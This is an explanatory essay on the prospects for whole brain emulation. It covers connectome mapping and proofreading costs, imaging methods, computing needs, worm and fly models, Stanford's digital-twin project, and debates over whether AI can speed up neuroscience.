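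Software has saved less labour on the fly so far. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained a program on proofreaders' past decisions and tested it on the male fly. It could deliver 90 percent of the value of one proofreading task for 20 percent of the cost. In a second test, it attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a proofreader four years. That is only a tenth of the labour the whole map required, and adding the fragments raised the share of connections captured by 1.3 percentage points. Januszewski and Jain wrote in September 2026 that PATHFINDER had become faster and more accurate after training on artificial neurons, but that checking and labelling a fly's brain still took years of human work.

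Each human correction can also help train the next program. But corrections are scarce for some species. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026) uses a test set with more than 20,000 merge-error cases each for mouse and fly, but only 60 for human tissue and 54 for zebrafish. A program that proofreads mouse neurons well may still fail on human ones, and researchers would have few examples to test it on.

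Laboratories can also save money by correcting fewer errors. In *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*, Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) found that simple measures of a whole network settle toward stable values as proofreading continues, so a laboratory can estimate when further corrections will hardly change its results. This helps researchers who study general patterns of wiring, but it is less useful for emulation because an overall measure can settle while many individual connections are still wrong.

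### Expansion, barcodes and X-rays

Software can also speed up imaging. An electron microscope can work up to seven times as fast if it first scans everything quickly and then rescans only the unclear areas. Other methods change the tissue or replace the electron microscope.

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show finer detail. Technicians embed slices of brain in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly. The microscope can't separate details closer than about 250 nanometres, but if the tissue swells 20-fold in each direction, details 12.5 nanometres apart end up 250 nanometres apart. Coloured markers can also show which proteins a synapse contains, which electron microscopes reveal poorly. The difficulty is that this swelling multiplies the tissue's volume by 8,000. A mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre would fill four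 litres, and a human brain almost 10,000.

In 2025 a light microscopy method called LICONN achieved a resolution of about 20 nanometres across each image and 50 nanometres in depth, with tracing accuracy comparable to electron microscopy. It imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, and 75 would need about five. These microscopes are standard models and much cheaper than multi-beam electron microscopes. E11 Bio expects faster light microscopes to match the speed and resolution of electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost, but this is a developer's forecast.

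Protein barcodes make tracing and proofreading easier by giving neurons different labels. Payne and colleagues injected a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 marker proteins. Every neuron received a random selection, so there were 2^18, or about 262,000, possible combinations. The team expanded the tissue, stained it repeatedly to see which proteins each cell contained, and used this to guide the tracing software. The software could then follow a labelled neuron eight times as far before making a mistake. It could also reconnect neurons across gaps, which would make a lost slice much less damaging.

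The test covered only 0.01 cubic millimetres, one 50,000th of a mouse brain, and the eightfold gain applies only to labelled neurons. In this small sample, four in five cells had a unique barcode. In a whole mouse brain, about 270 neurons on average would share each of the 262,000 combinations. Software could often tell these neurons apart by their position, and each added protein would double the number of combinations. Getting the viruses into every neuron is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a virus that spreads through the bloodstream but reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells.

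X-rays pass through samples several millimetres thick, so X-ray imaging would let technicians cut a brain into far fewer pieces and lose less tissue. Researchers had resolved single synapses this way by 2023, but the method is still too slow for a whole brain. It also requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that many research groups share, and strong radiation can damage the tissue. The other methods have improved more since 2023.

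If proofreading becomes almost fully automatic, Schons expects the first mouse map to cost a few hundred million dollars and later ones tens of millions, because the microscopes would already be paid for. For a human brain, he multiplies by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first map. That seems too low for electron microscopy. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, and scaling up Wellcome's imaging estimate by that factor gives $480 billion to $720 billion for imaging alone. Schons's figure is plausible only if imaging becomes much cheaper, as E11 Bio expects.

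Computers are closer than microscopes to being able to handle a whole human brain. Imaging a human brain in one year would produce about 600 terabits of data per second, which compression could reduce to about five. Google's data centres can already move 13,000 terabits per second internally. But 20 electron microscopes, each imaging 200 million voxels per second, could image a mouse brain in four years and would need about 9,500 years for a human brain.

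## From a wiring map to a working model

To turn a wiring map into a running model, researchers also need equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs and a computer fast enough to solve them. The claim that computing is enough depends on the computer arriving last, after the map and the equations. Computers have long been fast enough for small animals, and they are close to fast enough for the human brain if simple models of neurons are good enough.

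### Computing needs

Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, estimates that a digital neuron and its synapses need 1 million to 10 million operations per second and 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives these totals:

| Animal | Operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 3 × 10^8 to 3 × 10^9 | 0.3 to 30 megabytes |
| Fruit fly | 1.4 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 | 0.14 to 14 gigabytes |
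| Mouse | 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 | 0.07 to 7 terabytes |
| Human | 9 × 10^16 to 9 × 10^17 | 0.09 to 8.6 petabytes |

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of the mouse brain would need about 10^14 operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPU can calculate that fast but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so it would take four to seven of them to hold the model. With the same memory per neuron, a model of the human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or 4,500 to 9,000 of these GPUs. AI companies already run larger clusters. At Kurzweil's recent price for computing, the processing power in the table's last row would cost about $170,000 to $1.7 million.

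Researchers have tested a basic human-scale model on about 14,000 GPUs. It ran 120 times slower than real time. The bottleneck was communication between the GPUs, not calculation. Nobody has a map of human wiring to put into such a model, so the test was not an emulation.

As in the 2008 roadmap, the estimate depends mostly on how much detail the model of each neuron needs. Leaving synapses aside, a program that treats a neuron as a single point and updates it 10,000 times a second, using 10 operations each time, needs 100,000 operations per second. At the same update rate, a program that divides the neuron into 1,000 compartments and tracks 14 kinds of ion channel (pores that let electric current through the cell's surface) in each, using 10 operations per channel, needs 1.4 billion. For a whole human brain, the first model needs about 10^16 operations per second and the second about 10^20.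 Closing that 14,000-fold gap would take almost 28 years if computing power doubled every two years. Computing power could therefore still delay a human emulation, but only if the finer detail turns out to matter.

### The worm

A model of *C. elegans* needs at most 3 billion operations per second by these figures, and home computers reached that speed in the early 2000s. Researchers have had the worm's wiring since 1986 but still can't build a faithful emulation. In Nautilus' *The Big Problem With Big Science Ventures*, Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, called the failure to understand even this worm a "dirty secret".

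Researchers have been trying to build a working model of the worm since at least 1991, when two of them simulated how it crawls. A Japanese project in 2005 simulated more of its movement, but had to use machine learning to fill in unmeasured values. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began around 2011, combined the wiring with models of ion channels, muscles and a three-dimensional body. Its simulated worm can crawl, but in the version its developers described in 2018, signals passed only from the neurons to the body, so the worm could not react to its surroundings.

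The wiring map leaves out much of what these models need. It doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron, and it gives only rough clues to the synapse's strength, such as its size. It also doesn't show how a neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers can measure this with a fine glass electrode, but only in a few cells at a time, and they have to cut open and immobilise the worm. They have measured only a small share of the worm's ion channels this way, so modellers borrow values from other species.

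Even the worm's wiring is not fully certain. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. The maps also often miss gap junctions, which pass electric current directly from one neuron to another.

Many signals travel outside the wiring. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that drift between cells and change how neurons behave. By 2023 researchers had identified 461 pairings of these neuropeptides with their receptors. In another experiment, researchers activated individual neurons with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also communicate outside their synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

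Models also lack rules for learning. A real worm learns to approach a smell it associates with food, which requires some of its connections to change. A model with fixed connections can't learn this way, however accurate its wiring.

The most complete recent model is BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers introduced in 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in fine detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. Signals pass both ways between the neurons and the body, and the simulated worm zigzags toward a chemical as a real one does. The team checked its neuron models against electrode recordings from five cells and adjusted the synapses until activity across the network resembled recordings from real worms.

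Fitting a model in this way doesn't guarantee that its synapse strengths are right. If neurons A and B always fire together and both excite neuron C, a recording shows only their combined effect. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 then fit as well as 0.5 and 0.5, but the two models predict different responses in C when A fires alone. To tell them apart, researchers have to activate A without B, as the experiment with light did.

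A different approach ignores the biology and trains neural networks to predict the worm's activity from past recordings. Simeon and coworkers used recordings from 284 worms and could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. Each doubling of the data cut the prediction error by about 36%. They estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. With 16-minute sessions, as in one recent study, that would be about 2,200 hours of recording. Even a model trained on that much data would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

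The worm may be unusually difficult for its size. Many of its neurons use gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, it relies heavily on chemical signals, and its bending body makes neurons hard to track. The work has also had little funding. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation of any kind. A well-funded project might therefore succeed fairly quickly, but it would have to spend the money on measurements, because computers have been fast enough for two decades.

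### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and lack of money was not the problem. In 2009 he told a TED audience that if the project succeeded, a hologram of an emulated brain would appear before them in ten years (Mineault 2026, *The Future of the Brain, past and present*). In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which pursued related goals with about €1 billion over a decade.

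No emulated brain had appeared by 2019, and none has since. Blue Brain published models of parts of the rat brain, including one with 4.2 million neurons, about 2 percent of the rat brain's total by Schons's neuron counts. Schons credits the work with useful tools and data. Reviewers of a recent paper from the collaboration judged its results solid, but thought a much smaller part of the model would probably have produced them. The Human Brain Project removed Markram from its leadership in 2015 and turned partly to building software and databases for other neuroscientists.

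Observers offer several explanations for the shortfall. In a 2014 book, Koch and the psychologist Gary Marcus predicted that the first simulations would be inaccurate and lack computing power. Mineault blames Markram's overpromising and friction within a consortium of more than 100 institutions. Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for research on the brain, told Nautilus that the major flaw was starting a huge simulation without clear hypotheses. The neuroscientist Matteo Carandini objected that modellers did not know most of the details they wanted to include. Mineault agrees, adding that the tools to measure many of these details didn't exist and that the project never planned to measure them.

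Missing measurements are the most convincing explanation, because they also account for the failures with the worm, where there was no large consortium and computing was cheap. If computing power had been the main limit, a larger simulation should have revealed much more than a small one, but the reviewers found that it did not. Bad management surely made things worse. The Allen Institute ran large projects over the same years and delivered the maps and recordings it had planned, although such data is easier to deliver than a working brain.

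### Two models of the fly

The fruit fly is the best evidence for the claim that computing is enough, because a very simple model works surprisingly well once it has the real wiring. Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of the fly's brain in 2024. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) puts its size at about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, though Schons gives just over 127,000 neurons.

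All the neurons follow the same rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. Each input pushes a neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage drifts back toward its resting level, and the neuron fires if the voltage crosses a threshold. The size of the push depends on the number of synapses between the two neurons. Its direction depends on the chemical the sending neuron releases, which is inferred by software from electron microscope images.

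When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding. When they activated touch neurons in the antennae, it spread to the neurons that make a fly groom. Both results matched experiments in real flies. The model had no body, so it reproduced only the signals for these behaviours. It also left out learning, hormones and hunger, even though hunger changes how a fly responds to a taste.

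Shiu later became head of engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that connected the model to a virtual body. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) announced the result in March 2026 and claimed "91% behavior accuracy". Eon's technical account, published two days later, doesn't repeat the figure or report any measurement of how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matches a real fly's.

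In Eon's video, the fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean simulated dust off itself and then eats. The program repeats a cycle every 15 milliseconds:

1. Contact with food or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, such as two for steering and one for walking forward.
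4. Separate controllers turn these commands into movements of the body, which has 87 joints, and the movements change what the fly senses next.

A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. Eon's team set by hand how strongly each one it used would affect the body. A controller trained to imitate real flies produces the walking, so the brain model controls when and where the simulated fly walks but not how it moves its legs. The simulated fly's visual system is connected but hardly affects its behaviour, and Eon calls it somewhat "decorative". Escape from an approaching object works in the brain model, but Eon had not yet built it into the body.

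Within weeks, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body. They trained a neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia laboratory, who thinks that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested replacing the real wiring with random connections to see whether the behaviour changes. Eon's account does not include this comparison.

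Brunton's result shows that realistic walking is not evidence of a realistic brain. The simulated fly's choice of when to eat, groom or turn is better evidence, because Eon used command neurons whose roles researchers had already established in real flies. But using those neurons also builds part of the success into the model. The wiring contributes the path between the sensory neurons and the command neurons, which Shiu and colleagues had already tested without a body.

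Shiu told The Transmitter that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. Schons's minimum for a biologically faithful emulation includes several cell types, neurons with multiple compartments, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting chemical signals. Eon's fly has real brain wiring and a virtual body but lacks most of these features. It also leaves out the nerve cord, which controls much of a fly's movement. In June 2026 researchers published a map of how the fly's nervous system connects to the rest of its body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes local circuits that share control of behaviour with the brain. Eon hopes to add the nerve cord, which could replace some of the trained controllers with real wiring.

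### Stanford's digital twin

Some researchers hope to model the human brain without mapping its wiring. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people. Stanford expects to spend five years collecting the scans, and private donors are paying for the project. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and scientifically useful.

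The scans will use a powerful MRI scanner for detail in space and magnetic sensors for detail in time. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model forced to match both kinds of scan, as well as people's behaviour, will reveal activity in finer detail than either scan does and will rival recordings from inside the brain.

This is a hypothesis, and there is good reason to doubt that it will work for single neurons. Researchers identified about 16,000 neurons in one cubic millimetre of human cortex. Countless patterns of activity among those neurons would produce the same scan, so any estimate of which one occurred would depend on assumptions rather than data. The model could still predict scans well enough to help doctors, but it would not be an emulation. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes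 a review which similarly concluded that the accuracy of digital twins in general depends on how much of a living brain researchers can measure, as well as on computing power.

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether such models will explain anything. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) covers an exchange between Brunton and Mineault on whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain it, and whether that requires modelling the body. Others, including Meta and the brain-implant company Neuralink, released or began building such models in 2026, so we should soon have evidence of how well they predict brain activity.

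### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who also founded the Allen Institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that brain science would not accelerate as Kurzweil expected. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their reasoning in steps:

- Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
- The software must come from understanding the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
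- Understanding advances irregularly, and each level turns out to be more complicated than the one before. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake.
- Duplicating a brain also requires understanding how its parts behave.
- AI research was not advancing exponentially and would meet a similar brake.
- Therefore human-level AI was unlikely by 2045.

Allen and Greaves, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), wrote that understanding the brain's structure was "getting harder as we learn more" because closer study kept revealing more variation between neurons. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* gives their comparison with flight, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate how it flies because a modeller also needs to know how the parts work together.

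Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. His main objection was that the brain repeats its structures many times, so researchers have far fewer designs to understand than there are neurons. He also argued that a useful model must reproduce what a brain region does but can leave out most of the underlying biological detail.

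Allen and Greaves were wrong about AI, which advanced quickly without detailed knowledge of the brain. Kurzweil was right that functional equivalents could leave out the biology, but these equivalents are not brain emulations.

The evidence on repeated structure is mixed. One component Eon used, a 2024 model of the fly's visual system by Lappalainen and coworkers, covers tens of thousands of neurons with only 64 cell types. After they trained it on a visual task, it predicted the activity of neurons throughout the part of the system that detects motion. This is what we would expect if Kurzweil's argument is right. The worm has too few neurons for much repetition, which may be one reason it has been so hard to model. Human cortex probably contains a lot of repetition too, though not in the connections that make one person's brain different from another's.

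The complexity brake is harder to test, because nobody measures understanding of the brain on a scale that could show whether progress is speeding up. AI Impacts made the same criticism of the original essay. The worm research fits the idea, since a finished wiring map led researchers to hundreds of chemical signals that the map didn't show. The fly research is evidence against a strong version of the idea, because Shiu and colleagues ignored most of the known complexity and still got useful predictions.

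Allen and Greaves's claim about duplication has held up best. Researchers have been able to predict some responses from the wiring, but not to reproduce a whole animal's behaviour, even the worm's.

Duplicating a system requires some kinds of understanding but not others, and a study of a computer chip helps to distinguish them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502, the processor family used in early Atari games consoles. They had the complete wiring of its 3,510 transistors and could record every one while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study brain damage, and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. A neuroscientist might have called some of these "Donkey Kong transistors",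 but each performed a basic operation that wasn't specific to any game. Other methods revealed patterns in the chip's activity but not how it processes information.

The chip differs from a brain, partly because engineers designed it in a way that evolution would not, but the result is still a warning that complete data do not automatically produce understanding. It is also encouraging for emulation. Enthusiasts built the simulation by photographing a real chip and tracing its wiring, and it ran the games correctly even though the neuroscience methods could not explain how.

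The copy worked because a transistor follows a simple, well-known rule. Researchers have no such rule for most neurons. In 2023, a group led by Gal Haspel proposed measuring the rules for the worm's neurons by activating them in turn and recording how each responds to its inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues write that this would take thousands of hours of experiments, and that Haspel's group had not published a budget.

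## Whether AI and cheap computing can speed up the slow steps

No computer can run Haspel's thousands of hours of worm experiments. AI might shorten the work by choosing the most informative experiments, or by predicting some results well enough that nobody needs to do those experiments. The tool claim, that cheaper computing speeds up other fields because they use computers as tools, now depends mostly on how much AI can shorten this work.

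### Computing and measurement

Some research needs few or no physical experiments. A chess program can learn by playing against itself, and a proof checker can confirm every step of a mathematical proof. In such fields, researchers can use more computing power to make more attempts, and they find out almost at once which ones worked.

Machine intelligence turned out to be close to this kind of field, because its developers could use text and images that people had already put online instead of brain scans. The trend in computing could therefore help Moravec and Kurzweil forecast machine intelligence without helping them forecast emulation, which needs data that nobody has collected.

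The human-scale simulation on 14,000 GPUs is an example of computing advancing faster than brain measurement. Schons reports that the team at Fudan University in China extrapolated the model's wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. More GPUs could have sped up the simulation without supplying the missing wiring data.

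### AlphaFold

Predicting protein shapes needed both measurement and computing. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape determines what it can stick to. To find the shape in a laboratory, researchers have to isolate and image the protein, and a handful of proteins can take a PhD student years. In July 2021 the AI company DeepMind released shapes predicted by its program AlphaFold for nearly every human protein.

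Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) attributes this success to unusually good conditions. DeepMind could train AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a large public archive of protein shapes that laboratories had measured and recorded in a standard format. DeepMind also knew exactly what the program had to produce, and biologists already had ways to check the predictions.

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven protein structures and held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained AlphaFold on it half a century later. The archive doubled about every 3.4 years, much more slowly than transistor counts. AlphaFold also compares each protein with related ones from other species, which is possible because DNA sequencing became cheap. A forecaster in 1990 who looked only at computers would have missed the laboratory work that the sudden advance in 2021 depended on.

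Tracing neurons meets the same conditions. Google could train PATHFINDER on neurons that people had already checked, and proofreaders can compare its output with the images. AlphaFold's history would therefore lead us to expect the large savings in proofreading.

Predicting how neurons behave is harder, because no comparable archive pairs neurons' structure with their activity. Schons expects recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain infeasible in the near term, so modellers would have to infer activity from structure and chemistry. He calls this approach speculative but surprisingly underexplored.

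To train a program to do this, researchers need activity recordings and a brain scan from the same animal. Teams from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish while it performed tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019. One fish provides tens of thousands of neurons to learn from, so researchers might need only a few animals, but nobody knows. Schons thinks a series of studies, probably costing tens of millions of dollars, could show how much data a mammal would require. If the method worked, computing would replace the measurements that are now hardest to make.

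### Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, predicts in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (not the critique of Kurzweil with the same title) that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. By this he means systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can direct experiments through people or laboratory robots as well as analyse existing data. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed.

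Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He points out that the same few people tend to make them, often with little money, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or resources. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could work on many at once.

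The CRISPR example only partly supports the idea that more intelligence would speed up discovery. Biologists worked out what CRISPR does in bacteria only in the mid-2000s, when they could match its sequences to the DNA of viruses. Much of the delay came from a lack of sequencing data, which more intelligence alone would not have supplied. The claim that discoveries are mostly independent is also hard to test, because lists of discoveries leave out the projects that failed.

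Amodei doesn't think intelligence can do everything. He lists five things that limit it, and each has a counterpart in brain emulation:

| Limit | Amodei's example | Counterpart in brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed | Neurons grown in a dish take months to mature |
| Missing data | Physicists lack the results to choose between theories | Wiring maps don't show how strong each synapse is |
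| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Hundreds of chemical signals interact |
| Human constraints | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Ethical limits on research with human brains |
| Physical laws | Chips can hold only so many transistors | Living tissue overheats and scatters light |

These limits are why he predicts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. Experiments and new equipment need several rounds of work, and each round takes time. But he expects AI to find ways around many of the limits eventually, for example by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal test.

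Amodei applies the same forecast to neuroscience and expects cures for most mental illness within those 5 to 10 years. He thinks copying a person's brain into software is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technical and social obstacles will probably prevent it in that time, even with powerful AI. If he is right that 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress will fit into that period and emulation won't, then emulation needs more progress than that, is harder to speed up than the rest of biology, or faces social resistance.

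### Replies and later claims

McCarty replied in *Levers for Biological Progress* that many of biology's bottlenecks are "biophysical, rather than computational". Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells is routine in molecular biology but can take a week. The only reliable way to find out whether a plant gene will make a working protein in a bacterium is to try it. McCarty also suggested remedies, such as replacing the standard laboratory bacterium, which divides every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh species that divides every 9.4 minutes. Some of the slowness therefore comes from the choice of method, which supports Amodei's view that clever researchers can get around it.

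Laboratory work also requires manual skill and close observation. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, about a project that kept failing. Rodriques's laboratory took six months to trace the problem to a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket. To catch the leak, a robot would have to notice an oily film that should not be in the dish. Jacob Kimmel, who heads the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with biology research because it requires many small decisions based on faint signals. Neuroscience is hard to automate because researchers have to handle newborn mice and feel when an electrode has gone in wrong. Until robots can do this, even a very intelligent AI would need many trained people to carry out experiments.

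Others think Amodei is too cautious. In the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter asked how anyone could be confident that these bottlenecks can't be avoided, when AI would put far more thought into them than civilisation has put into any subject. This is a fair objection to assuming today's methods are permanent, but it gives no reason to expect a way around any particular bottleneck.

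Amodei has since become more specific about dates. In June 2026, in an essay on policy, he wrote that AI had made gains in biology similar to its gains in programming, where it now writes most of the code at major AI companies. According to Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, he conceded in August that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered. In November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

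Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible for cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness (Constantin, *Can AI cure cancer?*, 2026). Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, called the vision appealing but unlikely, citing large gaps in the understanding of biology and the time that human trials take. He expects steady, gradual progress (IT之家, *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症”*, 2026). Teslo likewise argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that a better drug does not make its trial shorter.

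Emulation needs no clinical trials, so that part of the dispute matters less for it, but the gaps in understanding matter just as much. In brain mapping, researchers have measured AI's gains most clearly in tracing and proofreading, which is software work on images that microscopes have already taken.

### What a superhuman AI would have to wait for

A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates how long a human emulation would take if AI removed every delay except the physical ones. The author used the AI model Claude extensively for the calculations and the writing, and the estimates are rough. The memo assumes that superhuman AI makes tracing and proofreading almost free and designs every experiment. These steps would remain:

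| Step | Time | What takes so long |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Test the method on mice | 2–4 months | At least one brain to scan, emulate and compare with behaviour |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing and imaging the tissue |

The steps mostly have to be done in sequence, so they would take 7 to 20 months in total. The memo concludes that emulation would take roughly a year or more after such AI arrived.

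The memo estimates that one electron microscope would need about 190,000 years to scan a human brain. One light microscope would need about 900,000 years using LICONN, the method that expands the tissue first, as laboratories have run it so far. Faster light microscopes exist, but their resolution is too low for tracing dense wiring. If engineers could combine their speed with LICONN's sample preparation, one microscope would need about 16,000 years. Finishing the scan in one year would then take about $4 billion worth of microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 people to process the tissue.

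A three-month scan would require four times as many microscopes, or 64,000. Nobody makes this combined instrument yet, so the schedule assumes that engineers can design it and factories can build tens of thousands within months. The memo calls this a modest industrial task limited mainly by the supply of components, which seems optimistic for a new instrument.

At one point the memo also describes a projected four-year electron microscope scan of a mouse brain as if it had already happened. When the memo appeared, nobody had scanned a whole mouse brain at a resolution that shows its synapses, so even scanning the test animal in the second step would be a first.

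The time needed for testing depends heavily on how often an attempt succeeds. If each round takes two months and has a chance q of working, the expected time is 2/q months, which is eight months if q is one in four and more than three years if q is one in twenty. Greater intelligence can raise q, but it can't shorten each round much. A mistake on a human brain would be worse, because scanning destroys the brain and researchers could not go back to record a chemical marker they had missed.

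The largest uncertainty is how synapses change as a brain learns. Microscopes that can show a synapse in full detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can image each synapse only once and can't see it change. They would instead have to stimulate neurons in dishes and examine different ones at different times. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and that 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but it doesn't establish how many are necessary.

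Computers could do some of this work by simulating the molecules in a synapse and calculating how the synapse changes. With current methods, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. If the cost of computing halved every two years and nothing else changed, the two would cost the same in 20 to 27 years. Better algorithms could make this happen much sooner, and superhuman AI could help most by developing them. Researchers would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

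If the memo is roughly right, the physical steps impose a delay of only a year or two. Working out methods, training people and finding money would then account for most of the time that emulation now seems to need. Schons doubts that AI can remove so much of that time. He expects extraordinary acceleration in some places, but not gains that multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. The disagreement is partly about the kind of AI involved, since the memo assumes a superhuman one and Schons was answering readers impressed by recent progress.

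### Money and people

Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the field probably receives low tens of millions of dollars a year. AI receives hundreds of billions, roughly 10,000 times as much. Slow progress in emulation may therefore reflect a lack of effort as well as the difficulty of the work.

Lack of funding is a convincing explanation for slow progress in scanning. Laboratories can buy more microscopes and divide the tissue among them, and $4 billion for a human scan would be a small fraction of what companies spend on AI in a year. The explanation is less convincing for modelling. The Human Brain Project, announced as a €1 billion effort, received about €607 million and did not produce an emulation, although it spent little of the money on the measurements that modelling still lacks. New money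 also takes time to have an effect, because laboratory skills take years of practice to learn. Slow progress may also partly cause the lack of funding, since funders have little reason to pay for a mouse emulation while nobody can emulate a worm.

Schons's forecasts depend openly on funding. He published them in 2026 and describes the mouse and human figures as optimistic:

| Emulation | Date | Cost | If things go badly |
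|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | 2029–2034 | About $100 million | No range given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | 10 times the cost, 10 years later |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

His error bars for a human emulation extend to the 2090s. This estimate also assumes that prices will fall, because he thinks the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment. The emulations he has in mind would combine data from many animals or people. They would behave like a typical brain of their species, without any particular person's memories.

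The mouse and human dates apply only if the emulation of a small animal succeeds. Schons wants to spend the first $100 million on a facility that records and scans many insect or fish brains in the same way, so that researchers can test which biological details a model needs. If nobody provides that money, which equals several years of the field's current spending, the mouse and human emulations will also be delayed, however cheap computing becomes.
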